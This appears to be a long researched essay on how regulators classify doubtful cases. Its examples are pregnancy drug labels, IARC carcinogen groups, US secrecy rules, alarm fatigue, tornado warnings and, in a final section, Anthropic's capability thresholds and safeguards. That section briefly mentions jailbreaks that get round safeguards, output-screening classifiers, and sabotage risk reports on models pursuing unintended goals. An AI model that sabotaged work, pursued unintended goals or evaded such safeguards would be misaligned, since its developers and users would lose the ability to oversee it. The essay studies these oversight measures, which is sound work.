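A randomised survey gives better evidence about the effect of the letters themselves. The Hospitalist reports that Robinson and colleagues gave 162 doctors four descriptions of pregnant patients, each with a possible drug and the full new-style information about it. Half of the questionnaires also showed the old letter. Doctors who saw the letter were more likely to prescribe category B and C drugs, but it made no significant difference for A and D.

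So the letter C had been reassuring some doctors. It may have led them to overlook real risks, or the summaries may have frightened others away from useful drugs. The survey cannot show which happened, because nobody knows the right answer for an imaginary patient. The second possibility matters because, as FDA notes, leaving a pregnant woman's illness untreated often puts the fetus at greater risk than the drug would.

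Some doctors make finer distinctions when they read the details. FDA's *Healthcare Providers’ Use of a Concise Summary to Prescribe for Lactating Patients* tested short headlines above the written summary for breastfeeding in 25 focus groups with 113 providers. Several providers said they would not prescribe an antidepressant with the headline "Potential safety concerns have been identified". After reading about a small human study further down, most preferred to weigh the benefits and risks for each patient. Similarly, *Prescribed medicines among pregnant women attending health facilities in Eritrea* applied both systems to the same prescriptions and reclassified many category C drugs as "safe" based on the full summaries.

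However, the new format has not led to much new evidence. Byrne and colleagues examined 290 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 and found human data on pregnancy for only 31 of them (10.7%), with no substantial increase after the rule took effect. This is unsurprising, since the rule requires companies to disclose a lack of human data but does not penalize them for it.

Where human data exist, a label's advice may not follow them. Patel, Sushko and colleagues found human pregnancy data for 46 drugs, but the label's main recommendation was consistent with those data for only four. Regulators can also keep rounding up after they replace categories with prose. *Cross‑Sectional Analysis of Pregnancy Labeling*, which compares five authorities, argues that a lack of data often leads them to use restrictive wording or to advise against a drug by default.

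FDA could have split category C instead. Australia's scheme has three versions of category B for drugs that a limited number of pregnant women have taken without apparent harm: B1 if animal studies are reassuring, B2 if they are inadequate or missing, and B3 if they show damage of uncertain relevance to people. Most of the pharmacists interviewed for *Medications and pregnancy* wanted to keep letter categories, alone or with a written description. B2 and B3 separate cases that the American C combined, and a busy doctor can still read them at a glance. But they share the other weakness of the American letters, because B3 looks worse than B2 even though nobody has shown that an untested drug is safer.

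### One agent in a thousand

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, evaluates whether chemicals, occupations, viruses and other agents can cause cancer. Critics have long pointed out that it almost never clears an agent. Perfetti and Smith (2019) counted the agents in each IARC group in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*, and Certifico's *List agents classified by the IARC Monographs* (2021) reproduces later totals.

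| Group | Carcinogenic to humans? | 2019 count | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 120 | 121 |
| 2A | Probably | 82 | 89 |
| 2B | Possibly | 311 | 315 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 499 | 497 |
| 4 | Probably not | 1 | Group removed |

Caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, was the only agent in Group 4. Under the old definition in GreenFacts' *IARC classification*, an agent generally qualified for that group only if evidence suggested that it did not cause cancer in either humans or laboratory animals. Caffeine and fluorescent lighting were in Group 3.

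Only about one in a thousand agents is in Group 4, partly because IARC doesn't evaluate a random sample of substances. It concentrates on agents that people encounter and that somebody already has reason to suspect. Perfetti and Smith tried to separate this effect from a reluctance to clear anything by reviewing the evidence on 100 agents chosen at random from Group 3. They judged that about a quarter belonged in Group 4. With a sample of that size, the number for all of Group 3 could be anywhere from about 80 to 170. It also depends on two reviewers' reading of the evidence, whereas IARC convenes a panel of specialists for each evaluation. Even so, if they were right about only a tenth of those cases, Group 4 should have had several more members.

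IARC removed Group 4 in 2019, when it revised its procedures after the *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), and caprolactam moved to Group 3. Little changed in practice because Group 4 had been nearly empty for decades, but the scale no longer has a separate category for agents with good evidence of safety. They now share a group with agents that hardly anyone has studied.

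This is not rounding up in the usual sense, because Group 3 is not a warning. It resembles the EU chemical labels described earlier, where a clean test and a missing test both leave the label blank, and it has similar consequences for testing. California uses IARC's findings as one source for its Proposition 65 list, so a study that points to cancer can be expensive for a manufacturer. A reassuring study may keep a suspected substance out of Group 2B, but it cannot put an unstudied substance in a better group than it would have been in anyway.

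IARC responds to complaints about its groups by saying that they rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Its *Preamble* (2019) distinguishes a hazard, something capable of causing cancer, from a risk, the chance that it will do so at a given exposure. IARC reports that it changed the title of its series that same year from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

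One complaint that categories have lost their meaning comes from mistaking a scale of certainty for a scale of danger, as doctors did with the pregnancy letters. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, many people were astonished to see it alongside tobacco. The estimates IARC cited attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to smoking. But IARC explained that the evidence was convincing for both, so Group 1 had not filled up with doubtful cases.

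This answer is weaker against the complaint about Group 3, because a scale that measures only the evidence for a hazard puts "no evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm" at the same lowest point. Someone interested in the strength of the evidence would still want to know which applies.

### Secrets and reasonable doubt

US government secrecy differs from the other two cases in that presidents have repeatedly changed its rule for doubtful cases. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order, which several presidents have replaced or amended.

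Under President Carter's 1978 order, an official with reasonable doubt about whether to classify information, or at what level, was to leave it unclassified or choose "the less restrictive designation". President Reagan reversed this in 1982. If it was doubtful whether information should be classified, it was to be "safeguarded as if it were classified", and if the level was in doubt, it was to be protected at the higher one. An authorised official then had 30 days to decide. The rounding up was therefore temporary, much like the one-year strict placement considered earlier.

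President Clinton reversed the rule again in 1995. If there was "significant doubt" about the need to classify information, "it shall not be classified", and if the level was in doubt, officials had to use the lower one. The change from "reasonable" to "significant" made the new default a little narrower, because an official with only slight doubts could still classify. President Bush's 2003 amendments deleted both provisions without replacing them, and President Obama's 2009 order restored them.

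If these rules had a large effect, it might show in the number of original classification decisions, in which an official determines for the first time that information needs protection. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the system, has published yearly totals. The figures below are in thousands, for fiscal years ending in September.

| Rule in cases of doubt | Original classification decisions (thousands) |
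|---|---|
| Protect for now (1982 order) | 1992: 481; 1993: 246; 1994: 205; 1995: 168 |
| Do not classify (1995 order) | 1996: 105; 1997: 159; 1998: 137; 1999: 170; 2000: 221; 2001: 261; 2002: 217 |
| No rule (2003 amendments) | 2003: 234; 2004: 351; 2005: 259; 2006: 232; 2007: 234; 2008: 204; 2009: 183 |
| Do not classify (2009 order) | 2010: 225; 2011: 127; 2012: 73; 2013: 59; 2014: 47 |

Classification decisions rose and fell as sharply while the rule stayed the same as they did when it changed. After changes to the rule, they fell by 37% in the first year of Clinton's order, rose by half in the year after Bush's amendments, and fell by about three quarters between 2009 and 2014. But they also fell by almost half from 1992 to 1993 under Reagan's order, and more than doubled from 1996 to 2001 under an order that told officials not to classify in cases of doubt. Nearly all of that increase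 came before the attacks of September 11. The jump in 2004 had disappeared two years later, although nobody had restored the deleted sentences.

Many other things were changing as well. The Cold War had ended shortly before the first of these figures, and the country was at war in Afghanistan and Iraq during the 2004 peak. The government may simply have had more plans and sources to protect then, which would be a real rise in hazard rather than inflation. The orders also changed much besides the rule on doubt. Clinton's order made officials set an earlier date for declassification in most cases, and Obama's made agencies review their classification guides and remove outdated instructions. The years 2003 and 2010 each fall partly under one order and partly under the next.

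The totals also leave out derivative decisions, in which officials apply an earlier original decision to new documents. Agencies counted about 95 million of these in 2012, compared with 73,000 original decisions. If an agency writes a broad classification guide, its staff can make fewer original decisions and still keep more documents secret. Nobody counted the doubtful cases either, or the times when an official considered classifying something and chose not to, so the table cannot show how often the rule made a difference.

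In 2006 the oversight office audited a sample of records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives, and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. These were old records under review for a second time, so the percentages may not hold for new decisions. But they suggest why changing the rule for doubtful cases might have had little effect. Such a rule would have settled only the questionable 12%. Officials had also kept the 24% secret, twice as many records, though these should have been open under any of the four presidents' rules.

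## Do people stop heeding warnings that are usually false?

When a strict tier includes many doubtful cases, being placed in it is a weaker sign of danger. How much harm this causes depends on how people respond. They may ignore a warning because they think the danger is too unlikely to justify acting, or because they have heard so many warnings that they no longer pay attention.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

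The cost-loss rule for sandbags also applies to warnings. A person should heed a warning if the chance that it is true exceeds C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss avoided. In the 1,000-product example, rounding up lowered that chance to 6.3%, so someone whose C/L is 10% would ignore the warnings on all 20 hazardous products. If the regulator had rounded down, 5 of those products would have carried no warning, but the same person would have heeded the warnings on the other 15.

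Suppose everyone heeds the small tier's warnings but only some people heed the large tier's. If the warning is the only protection, rounding up prevents more harm only if more than three quarters (15/20) of people still heed the large tier's warnings.

Rounding up makes the mild tier more trustworthy. Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). As *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* explains, an alarm that detects more events also tends to give more false alarms, which reduces compliance. In the example, someone who relied on the absence of a warning would never come to harm after the regulator rounded up.

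Roulston and Smith (2004) estimated the ratio of the cost of responding to the loss prevented for the villagers in Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio is 60/600, or 10%. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his calls might then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false calls.

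Roulston and Smith then asked how a forecaster should set the warning threshold, w, if more false alarms mean less compliance. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are reliable and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who comply equals w. If protection costs almost nothing, warnings prevent this share of all losses:

w × (1 − w²)

The share of losses prevented is the share of people who comply multiplied by the share of events that come with a warning. A threshold of 10% prevents only about 10% of losses because few people comply, and a threshold of 90% prevents 17% because most events arrive without a warning. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone complied.

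The best threshold is lower when people tolerate false alarms better. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a fairly tolerant public, it is about 30%. In that case, about 40% of people would comply at a 1% threshold and 79% at a 30% threshold, and the higher threshold would halve the expected cost.

But the gain falls below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold then removes most of the warnings, including those for real events. A classifier would have the same problem if few hazardous products gave a clear result. Roulston and Smith also assume the compliance curve, and they acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood.

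They would prefer forecasters to state probabilities, so that each user could apply their own ratio. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier research in which probabilities improved people's decisions but did not make them optimal. People may also misjudge a warning stated as a probability after the fact. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong.

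### How fatigue differs

Alarm fatigue in the strict sense is a decline in attention caused by repetition. It can affect even warnings that a person would heed if they thought about them. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), an early book on the psychology of false alarms, has chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what went wrong. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, writes that after a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened, but that repeated false alarms are different.

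If people ignore warnings because they judge them improbable, their response should depend on how often the warnings are true, and should recover once they learn that the warnings have become more accurate. If they are tired of warnings, their response should also depend on how many they have received, and they should be slower to react even to clearly serious warnings. A high share of ignored warnings fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, notes that warning fatigue has come to be "regarded as conventional wisdom".

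### Urgent reports from drug trials

Companies testing a new drug in the United States must urgently tell the FDA and the doctors running the trial about any serious and unexpected reaction they suspect the drug caused. In 2010 the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* changed these rules, partly to reduce reports that add nothing meaningful to what is known about a drug's safety.

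Most reports were still of little use five years later. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow, Casak and colleagues at the FDA reviewed a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015. According to RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*, 86% were uninformative or did not meet the criteria for submission. Given the sample size, the true share was probably between 80% and 91%. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complains that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

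This is probably because companies gain little from holding back reports. People in drug trials are often already ill, and a single case may not show whether the drug or the illness caused a reaction. A company that fails to report a real reaction may break the law and endanger patients, while an unnecessary report means some paperwork for the company and leaves most of the work of reading it to other people.

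The review measured how useful the reports were but did not test whether anyone had become slower to act on the useful ones. It is therefore good evidence that companies over-report, but weak evidence of fatigue.

According to RAPS, FDA followed the 2010 rule with guidance on the reporting requirements and draft guidance on how companies should assess safety data. In Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, an FDA official says companies should apply consistent thresholds when judging whether a drug caused a reaction, which should reduce the number of doubtful reports. The official adds that FDA planned to receive reports digitally so that it could more easily pick out real signals in the remaining reports.

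### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care were false or clinically insignificant. Missed alarms can be deadly. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) cites US reports of 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, though alarm fatigue may not have caused all of them.

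The research on fatigue itself is less solid than these figures suggest. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not properly define the term. Questionnaires were the most common measure, and only six studies observed alarms or responses directly. The findings conflicted on basic questions, such as whether experienced staff have more fatigue or less. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If repetition alone caused fatigue, the first group should have had more of it, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

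*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it timed the staff. The study covered 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, usually from a loose or faulty sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm an alarm for a severe problem, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for a milder one.

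Frequent alarms also slowed their responses to milder alarms more than their responses to severe ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the median response to severe alarms, but only about five to do the same for milder ones. If the relationship is linear, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median response for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for milder ones.

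Some of the staff interviewed described a cry-wolf effect, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms. The timings mostly support the second group. The slower response to milder alarms may not be due to fatigue, because busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true. The separate sound for severe alarms probably helped. If the hospitals had moved every doubtful alarm into the severe class, staff would have lost an easy way to tell which patients to see first.

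Hospitals have also tried to improve how staff respond to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which training that included setting alarms for individual patients reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue. Neither result shows that fewer false alarms alone made nurses respond better, because the nurses also learned how to handle alarms.

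### Alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as harmful drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. In the records examined in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them.

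Overriding an alert may be the right decision. The 2025 review describes a hospital whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgment would have overridden 44 of the 48. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit that leads doctors to overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

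The hospital replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily. Recovery from fatigue could explain this, but so could the cost-loss rule. If the hospital removed only insignificant alerts, 12 remained per admission, of which about four mattered. The chance that an alert mattered would then have risen from 8% to about 32%, which would persuade many doctors to take alerts more seriously even if they had never been tired.

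*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Doctors accepted 60% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with only small changes in between. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 96% of those for other patients. The doctors evidently distinguished between patients, perhaps because someone who has already taken a drug without trouble seems less likely to be harmed by it. These alerts were rare and specific, so the result doesn't show that doctors would stay attentive to dozens a day.

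### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Sheltering takes a few minutes and may save a life, so people who follow the cost-loss rule should respond about the same way whether 70% or 80% of warnings are false. If people respond much less when the share is higher, that would suggest fatigue or distrust.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had proved false. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to adjust for other differences between them. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

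*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey that asked 804 residents of counties with a recent tornado or tornado warning what they had done. The survey covered 17 events from 2008 to 2010. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, especially sheltering. In the main model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

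*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States that the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported acting on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted, perhaps because those who take shelter are more likely to notice when nothing happens.

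Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two surveys. Lim and colleagues' coefficients and standard errors imply that ten more percentage points of false alarms would change the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise. An 18% fall is outside that range.

Differences in method are a more likely explanation:

- Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, but they could not see whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast or escape, in ways the regression did not capture.
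- Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within weeks, while their memories were fresh. But the respondents came from only 17 events, so other differences between those places could look like an effect of false alarms. The response rate was 11%, and they urge caution about the result.
- Lim and colleagues had many more respondents, but relied on what people remembered about past tornadoes. Errors of memory could hide a real effect. The average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study.

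The dates may matter too. Lim and colleagues point out that the earlier telephone survey took place before social media and mobile emergency alerts were widespread. By 2016 people could more easily check whether a warning applied to them, and 55% of Lim's respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do.

Both surveys found that people know little about the accuracy of their local warnings. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. Lim's respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. This makes it hard to explain Trainor and colleagues' result by saying that people calculated the odds and decided not to shelter. If false alarms did change their behaviour, it was probably in some other way.

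An experiment can avoid some of these problems. PreventionWeb describes one at the University of Washington in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. Lim and colleagues, citing the same research, call the effect moderate and add that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. The evidence suggests that false alarms can weaken the response to weather warnings, but not that people stop responding after a few of them, as they do in the fable.

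People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In the telephone survey, 41% described it as a reasonable warning about an event that then didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning issued without good reason. A round-up rule produces many false alarms of the first kind, and people may mistake them for the second. Mackie advises explaining false alarms to the public, but Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service had no system for telling people that a warning had proved false, or why.

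Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is "on the fence" should issue the tornado warning, which amounts to a round-up rule. Simmons and Sutter, who are more sceptical, found that false alarms and longer warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms even if forecasters then miss some storms or give less notice.

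### Who has to respond?

Tornado warnings don't require anyone to take shelter, but many risk classifications impose duties, and this can greatly affect whether people heed them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that in a hospital's prescription-checking system, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Some of this difference arose because the hospital used reminders for less serious problems.

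A laboratory that has to put a virus of uncertain risk in a higher risk group must use the stricter containment even if its staff think the virus is harmless. False alarms waste the laboratory's money, but as long as it obeys the rule, they don't lead it to handle dangerous viruses with too little containment. A Proposition 65 warning, by contrast, protects shoppers only if they choose to act on it.

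People who are required to respond to warnings may still respond badly. Michels and colleagues list studies in which more than half of nurses silenced or disabled alarms. A regulator that must deal with every case can also run out of time, like the inspector with 15 visits. If FDA staff could closely study 50 urgent reports in a week and couldn't sort them first, about seven of the 50 would be informative at the 2015 rate.

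The best tier for a doubtful product can therefore depend on who will act on the classification. If the strict tier requires a company to use safeguards, the regulator can compare the chance of hazard with the threshold probability, as before. If it only adds a warning label, the regulator must also consider how many people will heed the label, and whether one more doubtful warning will make them less likely to heed other warnings.

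## What did Anthropic do when it could not rule out a dangerous capability?

An AI developer that sets capability thresholds usually decides for itself whether its model has crossed one, and must apply the safeguards if it has. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a round-up rule for these decisions in its policy from October 2024 to February 2026. During that time, it released several models with inconclusive test results.

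### The burden of proof

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with a burden of proof, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept this approach, staff assessing a notably more capable model had to do four things:

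- make a compelling case that they had identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause harm with it
- run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training
- forecast informally how much further training and better techniques would raise its scores before the next full assessment.

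The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to apply ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic said there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

If Anthropic had neither ASL-3 safeguards nor an adequate temporary substitute, the rule required it to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Anthropic also had to pause training comparable models until the security was in place. It therefore had a strong reason to build the safeguards before it knew whether it needed them.

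### Claude Opus 4 moves up

Anthropic first had this problem with its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sufficiently far below this threshold, but noticed some improvement on related tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to release its next most advanced model under ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

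That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It was clearly better than its predecessor at some weapons-related test tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more worrying. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. These results undermined the argument that ASL-2 was enough, though they did not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold, so the rule did not put every new model in the stricter tier.

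The precautions burdened both Anthropic and its users. The company expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. To prevent misuse, it added classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous biological information. The classifiers required moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic (2026) later called the burden on its operations "reasonable".

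Anthropic had also made ASL-3 slightly easier to meet in the month of the release. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than from theft.

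Nine months after promising to keep studying Opus 4, Anthropic still had no clear answer about biological risk. Its newer models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial involving laboratory work, but its results were ambiguous.

By then the safeguards that Anthropic had introduced as a precaution had become its normal practice. The status of Opus 4 mattered less, because its successors seemed to need the safeguards anyway. In a test of two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as evidence that a model did not need ASL-3, and a score above 80% counted as evidence that it did. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 85% and 91%.

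### Can Claude replace a junior researcher?

Another threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 and its successor already had. Anthropic also had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

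Most of Anthropic's tests for this threshold were "rule-out" tests. A low score shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. As models improve, more of the results therefore become ambiguous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, describes such a case. The model exceeded the set limits on most tasks in one suite of AI research problems. It scored 0.604 on another suite, just above the limit of 0.6. It solved 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, which was below the limit for that set.

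Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, to spend more than two hours trying the model on their own research. It had decided to rule out the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate was that it multiplied productivity by less than three. Nobody thought it could fully replace a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement with significant caveats. The median estimate was that it doubled productivity. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

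Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, which left it in a "gray zone" where Anthropic could not cleanly rule out the capability. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental supporting software. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work.

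Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the supporting software would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the five positive answers seemed inconsistent with the same people's other answers, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, which brought the final count of positive answers to zero out of 16.

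The company also found that the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for a junior researcher. Staff said the model had trouble managing week-long projects and revising its plans in response to new information.

### The extra reports

Anthropic did not rely entirely on these judgments. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Each report would meet the standard for the written case that AI R&D-4 required. Anthropic said this would let it comply with its policy without making "difficult calls about edge cases". It did not write a full case for Opus 4.5, but argued that its earlier report on Opus 4 and a preliminary audit of the new model would support one at least as strong.

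Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's release, and still said that the model had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, Anthropic did what the higher tier required, but it classified the model in the lower one. The company compared this decision to its cautious treatment of Opus 4.

### Was the survey good enough?

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down. He objected that the survey asked the wrong question. He argued that because the policy required Anthropic to rule the capability out, someone who saw a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold should have treated it as having crossed.

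The policy was a little less strict than this. Anthropic had to judge whether a model was "unlikely to reach" a threshold, though it also needed strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. But the survey did not meet even the "unlikely" standard. If all 16 people had seen a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the result would still have been zero out of 16. By the earlier formula for the threshold probability, a 50% cut-off makes sense only if a false alarm is as harmful as a miss. Here, a false alarm would mainly have required Anthropic to write a report that it was writing anyway.

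Mowshowitz also suspected that the follow-up questions might have reminded the five staff how important it was not to say yes. Anthropic had a good reason to ask, since some of their answers conflicted. But the system card doesn't describe any follow-up with the 11 who had said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Rechecking only the yes answers can lower the number of yes answers but can't raise it. Five out of 16 would have met the "fewer than half" condition from the previous survey, but Anthropic had set no such limit this time.

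Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause AI development. But under version 2.2, crossing AI R&D-4 would not have required a pause if the company had adequate security and a convincing written case. The stronger objection is that the final judgment depended on a few employees of Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

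### Does cost explain the difference?

Anthropic also had to decide whether these models could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Any model that could do so would have met the higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, and required ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had not yet defined.

In one trial, experts with PhDs wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that either of two results would be an important sign of rising capability. The group with Claude would have to score more than twice as high as the other group, or average fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. The group with Claude scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 critical errors.

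For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the error limit from 4.5 to 1.8, which it said further analysis and expert advice had shown to be more realistic. The group with Claude made 6.6 errors, above both limits, so the change did not affect the result, but it gave later models more room to improve before reaching the limit. Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed CBRN-4 but admitted that this was less clear than it would have liked.

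| Could the model... | Extra duties if it could | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make weapons? (Opus 4) | ASL-3 safeguards, already prepared | Could not rule it out, so applied the safeguards |
| replace a junior researcher? (Opus 4.6) | A written case about unintended goals | Ruled it out, but wrote the case anyway |
| substantially help a state weapons programme? (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Ruled it out with some doubt |

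The pattern is consistent with the burden of the safeguards influencing Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic accepted extra duties in the two cases where it could meet them. In the third, it could not have applied the safeguards at short notice, since nobody had specified them. It later wrote that strong safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

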